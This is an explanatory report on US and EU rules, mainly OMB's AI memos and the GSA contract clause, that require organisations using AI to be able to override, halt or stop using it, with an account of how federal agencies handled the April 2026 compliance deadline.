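# Rules that make buyers of AI demand the power to override and stop it

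## What it means for a rule to demand controllable AI

Governments and financial supervisors increasingly expect an organisation that buys an AI system to stay in control of it, which means being able to correct its decisions and, if things go badly, to shut it down or stop using it. These expectations appear in statutes, White House memos, purchase contracts and guidance to banks. They apply mainly to US federal agencies, to banks and trading firms, and to companies and public bodies in the European Union that use AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring or credit.

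A buyer that asks a seller for this sort of control may be obeying one of these rules or protecting its own interests, and the two look much the same from outside. A benefits office, for example, has good reasons of its own to avoid software it cannot stop. But control costs money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that human oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for buying an AI agent, which is that it works without much supervision. Without the rules, buyers would probably still want some control, perhaps much less than the rules require, but how much is an open question.

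### Five different powers

Imagine a benefits agency that buys an AI system to triage claims. In the first year, the system reads each application, gives it a risk score and puts it in a fast queue, an ordinary queue or a queue for fraud checks. Caseworkers handle the rest. In the second year, the agency connects the system to its letters and payments and lets it work as an agent, carrying out tasks of several steps by itself using other software. It writes to claimants for missing documents, updates their files, and suspends payments when the documents do not arrive.

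To *override* the system means to disregard, change or reverse a single output or decision. In the first year this is easy. A caseworker looks at a claim in the fraud queue, sees nothing wrong with it and removes it. In the second year the agent has often already suspended the payment by the time a caseworker disagrees, so the caseworker has to restore it and pay the arrears.

*Halting* the system means interrupting it while it is running, so that it takes no further action. This matters a great deal for the agent but hardly at all for the first-year system, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it.

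An organisation *discontinues use* when it decides to stop relying on the system. Here, the agency goes back to sorting claims by hand or buys something else. *Contract termination* ends the legal relationship with the seller, including the licence and the payments.

A *fail-safe* is a mechanism that brings a system to a low-harm state when something goes wrong, whether or not a person acts. Chemical plants have long had them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. Similarly, if the agency's AI agent lost its connection to the claims records, payments could continue at the last approved amount and new claims could go to staff. Somebody has to choose what counts as low harm, though, and an agency more worried about fraud than hardship might freeze the payments instead.

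The term "off switch" blurs the differences between these powers, each of which can exist without the others. The agency may be able to cancel its contract on thirty days' notice but have no way to interrupt a job the agent started this afternoon. Its caseworkers may be able to override any single decision while the agent goes on to make a thousand more. The fail-safe will catch a lost connection even when nobody is in the building, but it won't stop an agent that is suspending the wrong people's payments without any technical fault.

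The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, issued an AI contract clause in the autumn of 2026 that separates temporary suspension from termination for cause. The government may suspend use of a large language model "at any time", as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Termination for cause has its own financial terms, including a cap on what the contractor owes for decommissioning, at 25% of the affected order. A contractual right to suspend use does not ensure that anyone can halt the model partway through a task, because that depends on how the seller built the system.

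Halting an agent also differs from undoing its work. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider term, interruptibility, for the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, but it treats reversal as a separate job for whoever controls the environment the agent runs in. In the claims case that could be the agency, the company that hosts the software, or both. Some effects cannot be reversed. Paying a claimant's arrears, for example, does not return a flat they lost because the money stopped. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail for this reason.

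Organisations also seem to lack something different once a system starts to act. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop looked possible but never came, people mostly had a practical way to intervene in biased risk scoring, fraud and similar harms but no clear authority to use it, while for agents and physical machines the means of stopping were mostly missing. These are language models' judgements about what might have happened, so they deserve some caution, but they fit the claims agency rather well. It needs to settle who may overrule the score in the first year, and it may lack the control it needs in the second.

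### Rules on buyers and rules on sellers

A rule can impose duties on either the buyer or the seller of an AI system. The EU AI Act calls them the *deployer* and the *provider*, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. "Buyer" and "seller" are accurate enough for most purposes, although an agency that builds its own system is both deployer and provider.

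Rules on buyers directly create demand for controllable AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, governs only federal agencies' own use of AI and places no duty on software companies. But it requires agencies to be ready to stop using a system, which gives them a reason to look for one they can stop using.

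Rules on sellers put a stop control in the product whether or not buyers ask for one. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in a way to interrupt them. The Act also regulates buyers, because it requires deployers to ensure that people oversee the systems they use.

The difference between rules for sellers and rules for buyers matters when working out what buyers want. If every high-risk product in Europe has a stop control because the law requires one, sales of those products are no evidence that buyers want one. Tender documents are better evidence, but a buyer may have copied the wording from a rule. The two kinds of rule also depend on each other, because a stop button is of little use to a customer that has trained nobody to press it, and an agency can ask for a feature that no seller offers.

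Binding rules about stopping AI are still scarce. Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and company frameworks that mainly concern AI, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service, for instance by letting a regulator suspend it. He did not include OMB's memo, GSA's contract clause or the rules for banks and trading firms, so the count is a poor guide to how many buyers face some duty.

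### From the duty to the product

Several steps separate a rule on buyers from software that stops on command, and the demand can be weakened or lost at any of them.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding claims to critical federal benefits, and high-impact AI is subject to a set of minimum practices. The claims agency might reason that its first-year system only sorts the claims and that caseworkers decide them. If its officials put that view in writing and the agency's Chief AI Officer does not overrule it, the minimum practices do not apply. Even when they do apply, some are conditional, such as the fail-safe, which OMB asks for only "when practicable".

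Next the agency has to turn the duty into an internal policy. Perez offers four useful questions for testing such a policy: what can people interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A policy that only commits the agency to "appropriate human oversight" leaves all four open. The likely result is that caseworkers are the first to notice the agent suspending payments to people who have only moved house, while the one person with authority to cut off its access works in another department and doesn't know about the problem.

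Tenders and contracts can turn a buyer's duty into a seller's duty. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its clause, required contracting officers to insert a term obliging the seller to provide a means of human oversight and intervention. The seller also had to provide, on request, the information an agency needs for the impact assessment that OMB's memo requires. But a phrase like "a means of intervention" is broad. A seller could offer a screen on which staff approve or reject single decisions, which would let the agency override the system but not stop it. The seller's standard terms can also undo what the tender required, which is presumably why GSA's final clause prevails over conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

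Whether a buyer can use the controls promised in the contract depends on the seller's design. As Perez explains, an AI model only outputs requests, and a surrounding program with its own passwords and accounts carries them out, for example by sending an email or suspending a payment. That program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. A "pause" button that only sends the model an instruction to stop is much weaker, since it relies on the model to comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore tells developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's own reasoning. Even well-built controls can be split between two organisations. If the seller runs the program and the agency holds the keys to the payment system, each can stop part of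 the work, but neither may be able to stop all of it.

The last step is the evidence that the agency and the seller keep for an auditor. According to Wiley's alert, a contractor shows compliance with GSA's final clause by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting its own due diligence. These records can show that everyone agreed to the terms, but to show that the agent stops, somebody would have to stop it and record what happened. An auditor could also find the right clause in the contract, a working stop button in the product and a complete file, and still miss that nobody at the agency has permission to press the button.

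### How hard each instrument binds

The instruments also differ in what happens to an organisation that ignores them, and statutes are the most binding. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can order the recall of a system, which, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, includes disabling the use of a system that deployers already have. Loosening a statutory duty like this generally takes new legislation.

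An executive memo comes next. OMB requires agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that falls short of the minimum practices, and an agency would find it hard to defy the office that oversees its budget. The memo also directs agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose payment the agent wrongly suspended could not enforce that instruction using the memo alone. A memo is also easy to replace, and the 2025 memo itself rescinded an earlier one.

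A contract clause ranks below the memo because it binds only those who sign the contract. As Will notes, GSA's clause is a policy that the agency can rescind until it takes the clause through formal rulemaking. For the seller, however, the clause matters more than OMB's memo, because the seller is not bound by the memo but can lose the contract by breaking the clause.

Supervisory guidance is the weakest of the four. In April 2026 three US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers how banks should test and monitor the quantitative models they use. It contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads the bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

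## The US federal duty to stop using AI that does not comply

Since 2024, the White House has required federal agencies to follow minimum practices when they use AI for consequential decisions, or stop using it. The Biden administration introduced this rule in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21, a shorter memo on accelerating federal use of AI. The new memo is more favorable toward the technology but keeps the rule.

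### What an agency has to work out

The benefits agency first needs to know whether its software counts as AI. OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so a scoring tool that adds ten points for every change of address would not count. A statistical model that learned its weights from past claims would count, however simple it is. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a legal history of the two memos, think this matters because agencies use very simple models for high-stakes purposes. They cite a set of logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks.

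A covered use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety, or access to government services. OMB presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, police risk scores, federal hiring, and decisions about who gets or keeps a benefit.

The presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for the decision, so the claims agency can still argue that its caseworkers make the decision. The list in the 2024 memo was broader. It covered AI that agencies used "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of the listed activities, which would probably have included a risk score that caseworkers consult.

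OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies have still argued that human review takes a use out of the category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which advises agencies on hiring, told them that most AI in recruitment is not high-impact, as Alder reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review is the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will obviously greatly influence who gets the job. OPM's test makes sense if the official does all that work. But an official who did would save little time by using the tool,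 so officials will be strongly tempted to do less and call it a full review.

High-impact AI has to meet seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, if necessary by querying the seller's service and observing what comes back.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which needs a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
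3. Monitor the system for poor performance and adverse effects.
4. Train its operators to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place.

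An agency whose AI does not comply may still be able to use it in a pilot programme. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the practices still apply where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of months or people, so the claims agency could perhaps run its payments agent in one regional office for a year as a pilot.

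The other way to keep using a non-compliant system is a waiver, which excuses that specific system from one or more practices. The Chief AI Officer must conclude in writing, after a risk assessment, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons. A waiver can last any number of years, but the officer must certify every year that it remains valid.

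The Department of Homeland Security has gone further and now lets its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, as Wilkinson reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices. But those conditions probably don't protect the rules that the department added itself, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

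If the use is high-impact, a required practice is missing and no exemption applies, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty is limited to "AI functionality", and OMB's rules apply only to the parts of a system that rely on AI. The claims agency would therefore have to remove the score or the agent but could keep the case-management software around it. OMB does not define "safely" or set a deadline for finishing the removal. A footnote in the 2024 memo left agencies to decide how to decommission existing AI without significantly disrupting essential government functions, and "safely" probably reflects the same concern.

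The introduction to the 2025 memo adds two more broadly worded duties. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level, and they must stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. The plan is useful because an agency has to make it before anything goes wrong.

### How the memo treats override, halt and fail-safe

None of this requires that anyone be able to halt the system while it is working. The memo comes closest in the fifth practice, where OMB tells agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB also asks for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

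OMB does not define "intervention". At the claims agency, it could mean that a caseworker can override a suspension before it takes effect, that a supervisor can halt the agent, or only that somebody restores the money after the claimant complains. The sixth practice supports the power to override, since a human review is of little use if the reviewer cannot change the result. But that review comes after the decision, and the practice applies only "when appropriate".

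The fail-safe requirement has two qualifications. An agency can conclude that a fail-safe is impracticable, or it can point to its existing practices. The second is odd, because an agency that has never built fail-safes could use that history as a reason not to start.

In a footnote, OMB gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Software that closes a gas valve when it detects a leak would be one such mechanism. If a person had to approve the closure, gas would keep flowing while they read the alert. OMB accepts that human approval is impracticable here, but the agency using the mechanism must still decide who oversees it and who answers for it. Good control therefore does not always require a person to approve each action, because it is sometimes safer for the system to act immediately.

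The same footnote appears in the 2024 memo, attached to a different rule. In that rule, OMB required a fail-safe whenever "immediate human intervention is not practicable". In the 2025 version, the practicability test applies to the fail-safe itself. The footnote's example fits the old wording better, because it describes a situation where human approval is impracticable and doesn't show when a fail-safe would be impracticable.

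The drafters may only have been trying to shorten the memo. Friedler and Selbst put the 2024 memo at about 14,700 words and its 2025 successor at about 9,700, and they warn that it is often hard to tell whether a cut reflects a change of policy. Either way, if the claims agency's agent suspends payments overnight, when no caseworker is at work, the 2024 wording would have required a fail-safe, while under the 2025 wording the agency can argue that it doesn't need one.

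The first sentence of the practice could be read as already requiring a way to stop the agent, since no oversight of a fast-moving agent is suitable if nobody can interrupt it. On that reading, an agency that cannot halt its agent fails the fifth practice and must discontinue use. This is probably the better reading for an agent that can do serious harm in an afternoon. However, the agency itself judges what is suitable, and OMB requires it to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk. The memo also names no specific control that an agency must have to comply. An agency whose caseworkers could only approve or reject individual suspensions might therefore believe in good faith that it had complied.

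The memo's duty to discontinue use is therefore much stronger than its provisions on overriding and halting. That duty depends on someone in the agency admitting that a practice is missing. Once someone does, OMB makes no exception for cases where stopping would be impracticable, so the agency would need a waiver to keep using the AI.

### Why an agency would want a system it can remove

The duty to stop using a system can arise long after a successful launch. For example, the seller might update the model behind the payments agent. OMB requires agencies to reassess a system after significant modifications, meaning changes that make earlier evaluations or training misleading. If the claims agency cannot finish the reassessment, it may have to take the agent out of service, perhaps at short notice. That would be very disruptive if the case-management software no longer worked without the agent,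 or if the staff who knew how to process claims by hand had left.

A sensible agency would plan for this when it buys, by looking for AI that it can detach from the rest of the software and making sure it can retrieve its records in a usable form. OMB encourages some of this by recommending contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and by favouring products that work with others. OMB's acquisition memo, M-25-22, and GSA's contract language address purchasing more directly. The GSA language was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

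Safely removing an agent also involves some ability to halt it. Before the claims agency can drop its payments agent, it has to prevent new suspensions, cancel the ones already scheduled and find the cases the agent left half finished. But an agent that takes a week to shut down in an orderly way might satisfy the memo, and a week is far too long if the agent is stopping payments to the wrong people.

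The duty also gives agencies an incentive to classify their tools as less than high-impact. Doing so requires a written explanation, which is much less work than redesigning a tool or maintaining a manual process. An agency can also obtain a waiver if compliance would seriously impede critical operations, which is easier to show when the agency cannot function without the system. The agencies that have made themselves most dependent on their AI therefore have the strongest case for being allowed to keep using it.

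### How the 2025 memo differs from the 2024 memo

The 2024 memo had two overlapping categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra duties for the rights-impacting kind. The 2025 memo merged them into high-impact AI. The main differences that affect control are these:

| Provision | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Stop using non-compliant AI from 1 December 2024; also stop "as soon as is practicable" if risks remain unacceptable | Safely discontinue non-compliant AI; cease use if proper risk mitigation is impossible |
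| Fail-safe | A duty where nobody could intervene immediately | A duty when practicable and consistent with existing practices |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not take without additional oversight | Ensure oversight suitable for the use |
| Opt-outs | Offer a human alternative to rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No general duty; opt-outs in pilots when possible |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides on written grounds, reports to OMB and certifies yearly | Essentially the same |
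| Extensions | OMB could allow up to one extra year | None |
| Pilots | No exemption for pilots in real-world use | Exempt if limited and certified |
| Finding that a listed use falls outside the rules | Chief AI Officer decides after a risk assessment and reports to OMB | Another official may decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB can ask to see it |

The opt-out let members of the public ask for a human instead of the AI. Even in 2024, OMB allowed exceptions, such as for AI that agencies used solely to detect fraud, and a Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out if it would impose undue hardship on the agency. Offering a human alternative would also have helped the claims agency discontinue the AI if it ever had to, because the agency would have needed to keep some caseworkers who could process applications without it.

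The 2025 memo also dropped the duty to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Friedler and Selbst see the removal of notice and opt-outs as a move away from individual rights and towards managing risk. They were more surprised by how much remained, including the duty to comply or stop. Friedler worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has some stake in its legacy, but the continuity is plain from the two texts.

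### Where OMB gets the power to order a stop

The rule draws on work by both parties' administrations. In December 2020, President Trump signed an executive order, still in force, that set out nine principles for federal use of AI. That month Congress also passed the AI in Government Act, which told OMB to issue guidance to agencies, and it repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Friedler and Selbst trace most of the rule's practices to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding White House white paper from 2022. The 2024 memo repeats some of its sentences on testing almost word for word.

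President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned these ideas into an instruction to OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and gave OMB sixty days to revise the memo. Friedler and Selbst think the framework survived because any government that wants hundreds of different offices to follow broad principles needs a document that turns those principles into tasks. They also note that some officials had served in both administrations.

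When OMB consulted the public on a draft, one commenter doubted that it had the statutory authority to make agencies stop using AI. In its response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB cited the AI in Government Act and a passage in the Advancing American AI Act that lets OMB's director address any other issue relevant to "appropriate use". It added that it has long had the power to set binding policy on agencies' information technology.

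The wording OMB relied on does not mention stopping a system. OMB therefore has to argue that its power to set conditions for using AI includes the power to decide what happens when an agency doesn't meet them. That seems reasonable, particularly given its older authority over information technology. But revoking Biden's order removed the clearest instruction to set minimum practices, so the duty now depends more on the statutes. Both memos contain a clause meant to preserve the remaining provisions if a court blocks one of them. A court may never have to decide whether OMB has this power, since an agency that dislikes the duty is more likely to seek a waiver than to sue the White House.

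The duty to stop using noncompliant AI is mandatory but has no stated penalty. Some commenters wanted OMB to make approval of agencies' budgets depend on compliance. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not think it necessary or appropriate to commit to that penalty in advance.

Early results under the 2024 memo were uneven. According to Friedler and Selbst, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses that affected safety or rights and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but wrote thoughtful evaluations of deployed systems without extensions. The Department of Justice reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. For every deployed system that it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None", even for gunshot detection, which is known for false alerts. An agency that finds no risks is unlikely to stop using a system. Friedler and Selbst conclude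 that the memos' effect will depend on how willing each administration is to enforce them.

### Uses and people outside the rule

The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. When OMB made this exclusion in 2024, commenters worried that agencies could cite a minor security purpose to exempt immigration or law-enforcement tools. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify and that Biden's order required the exclusion anyway. The exclusion remains, although the order is no longer in force. Separate policies govern the excluded systems, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

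Intelligence agencies have a broader exemption. OMB encourages but does not require them to follow the seven practices, and they have no duty to stop using AI that does not comply, even an ordinary hiring tool. The Defense Department must follow the practices outside its national security systems, but it does not have to list its individual uses of AI, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether it complies.

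The 2025 memo also applies only to federal agencies. In 2024, OMB had declined to extend the practices to state and local bodies that run programmes with federal money. If the claims agency were a state office paying out federal funds, the memo would not require it to stop using the same agent.

The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose payments the AI agent suspends has to rely on other law, such as constitutional due process or an existing right of appeal. OMB stressed that its practices supplement those protections. But an appeal mainly corrects one person's case, so the agency could restore that claimant's payments and leave the AI agent running for everyone else.

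M-25-21 has no expiry date and appears to remain in force unamended. OPM was still applying its high-impact test in August 2026, and the Homeland Security directive that took effect in September follows its provisions on sharing AI code. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo issued that December, requires new terms in contracts for large language models and lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

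## What agencies did when the federal deadline came

By 3 April 2026, an agency using high-impact AI had to have the minimum practices in place, rely on a waiver or the pilot exemption, or stop using the system. The deadline prompted agencies to act, and around that date several filled in missing paperwork, withdrew a few systems and removed the high-impact label from others. But there is very little public evidence that anyone gained a new ability to stop a system that was going wrong.

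The fullest account is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop, which covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish every year. Some agencies said they had complied, some stopped using a system, some decided a system was not high-impact after all, and some said nothing. Several did more than one of these.

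### Agencies that reported compliance

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had the most to do, filled in nine fields on risk management for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. That looks like an improvement for a department that had needed extensions for almost all its uses under the 2024 memo, though a completed field may contain only the words "in progress". In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler said she was disappointed by how little the VA's 2025 entries explained about protecting veterans compared with the year before. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care and publishing less about it.

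The Department of Labor also reported full compliance, which was easier because it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

NASA said that its single high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory, posted a week earlier, listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The State Department had two high-impact uses left, and its inventory had no information about an appeal process for either. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one in operation that did not yet meet all the requirements, and told FedScoop that it was still "coordinating across internal offices".

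OMB's memo doesn't allow extra time for unfinished work, and FedScoop mentions no waiver at any of these three agencies. They seem to have thought it was enough to be making progress by the deadline. In practice, the duty to stop was therefore less strict than its wording suggests, although the agencies did have to account for what was missing.

There is also little evidence of any effect on what agencies ask sellers for. The VA had to find out whether each of 90 systems had a fail-safe, and may well have asked the sellers. But no agency in FedScoop's account mentioned requesting a new control or turning down a product that lacked one.

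### Uses that agencies stopped

The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but it did not name any systems. NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but its April inventory listed one high-impact tool as retired, and that tool had been in a pilot earlier in the year. GSA reported no terminations. Its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not tell whether GSA had anything to terminate.

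The Department of Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had retired three high-impact tools. The Coast Guard had used one to spot people in distress in the water. The other two, both from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), were a résumé screener introduced only in January and the "Hurricane Score". ICE had used the score since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases went ahead.

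Agencies drop software for many reasons, so the deadline may not explain every retirement. The 2025 inventory already listed 314 retired uses, about 9% of the total. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies federal AI at the Brookings Institution, guessed that ICE gave up the Hurricane Score because it hadn't helped in the way the agency intended.

If the memo caused even some of the withdrawals, agencies have a practical reason to buy AI that they can remove. But the withdrawals are poor evidence of demand for a way to halt a system, because ICE could stop using a risk score simply by telling its officers to ignore it.

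### Uses that agencies reclassified

An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by deciding they never applied. In its April inventory, the Department of Energy took the high-impact label off two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. EPA did the same for a records management system. Some of these decisions were probably right. Copilot is a general office assistant, and whoever first labeled it high-impact may have been overcautious.

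More worryingly, Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading an app that verifies travellers' identities, and it erased its answers on the app's risk management. In those answers, the agency had reported an established appeal process, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a list that the data website AI Analytics compiled from the federal inventory. Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, which it described as an advanced search function. It also upgraded an airport screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact.

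ICE avoided the deadline for its licence plate reader in another way, by changing the tool's label. The reader had been operational since September 2025, but the July inventory listed it as a pilot, and ICE deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". If officers kept using the reader as before, the new label removed the pressure to finish the safeguards without making the tool easier to control.

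Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, most (175) became high-impact under the new memo, while 32 lost their special status. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help the FBI sort threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency argued that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses gained the high-impact label for the first time.

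The matched uses leave out many systems that were new or had changed their names. In the full 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security used the "principal basis" argument for ELITE, a Palantir tool that supplies leads to ICE, saying it outputs only standardised address data.

Wirtschafter considers the "principal basis" test extremely narrow. Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, because it can be very hard to tell what a decision was based on when a person and a model both contributed. Agencies have struggled to apply the test consistently. Brookings found that one Justice office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another office listed what seems to be the same tool as not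 high-impact.

When an agency downgrades a use of AI, this rule no longer leads it to demand control over the system. But agencies would have little reason to argue their way out of the duty if it were no burden.

### The August 2026 memo on hiring

The clearest sign that the duty had been affecting agencies' behavior comes from hiring. According to Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by OPM's chief information officer, agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI used in hiring was high-impact, and some were holding back from using it. OPM wanted to speed up hiring, which took 87 days on average, so it published its own reading of OMB's test, under which most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact.

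In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), applied this reading to drafting job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing completed hiring rounds. Even software that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the category, as long as officials make the decisions themselves.

Under OPM's memo, a use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record, or if an official's written reasons merely repeat the AI's. Each score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers. OPM also supplies a template with checkboxes for the written explanation that goes to the Chief AI Officer. OPM consulted OMB in writing the memo, but the assessments are not official OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own.

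An agency that follows the memo carefully will want software that shows which lines in a résumé are behind each score, because its officials need those lines to reach their own conclusions. Having them makes it easier for officials to override the AI. But nothing in the memo would lead the agency to ask for a way to stop it.

### Waivers

Agencies have disclosed hardly any waivers, which could have become their main way around the rules. In the autumn of 2025, 17 of 20 published compliance plans described a process for granting waivers and none reported having approved one, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). After the April deadline, FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had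 also classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the tool didn't need a waiver.

Agencies could have granted more waivers that they have not made public. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) found that neither Homeland Security nor GSA had disclosed whether it had granted any. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of every waiver by 3 April, and to publish totals even for uses they keep off their public lists.

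A simpler explanation is that reclassifying a system takes much less paperwork. An agency that can plausibly say its staff make the decisions has little reason to ask for a waiver.

### Agencies that said nothing

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop in April nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop reported that OMB had given the department five short extensions under the 2024 memo.

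Langevin argues that agencies with few staff and little money will struggle to meet OMB's demands. That may well be true of small agencies, but it does little to explain the silence of Justice and Homeland Security, which reported more high-impact AI than any other department except the VA. Health, by contrast, had little to report if its labels were right. It listed 447 uses of AI, the most in government, but called only two of them high-impact.

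A department that said nothing may have excellent controls or none, but it missed the deadline without any visible penalty. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July with the Homeland Security systems whose safeguards were undocumented. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

### What the inventory shows about fail-safes

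OMB combines the agencies' lists into one federal inventory. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact: 215 at the VA, 114 at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and the rest spread thinly. For those uses, one of OMB's questions was whether the AI had "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers:

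| Fail-safe | High-impact uses | Share of all 445 | Share of the 128 with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 37 | 8% | 29% |
| In progress | 81 | 18% | 63% |
| Not applicable | 10 | 2% | 8% |
| Not stated | 317 | 71% | – |

OMB required an answer only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, so agencies were allowed to leave the field blank for pilots and projects in development. This could explain the 317 blanks. AI Analytics' list of 115 high-impact uses with a named vendor supports this explanation. The list covers the question about appeals rather than fail-safes, but at least 13 of its 19 blanks are for pilots or unfinished projects.

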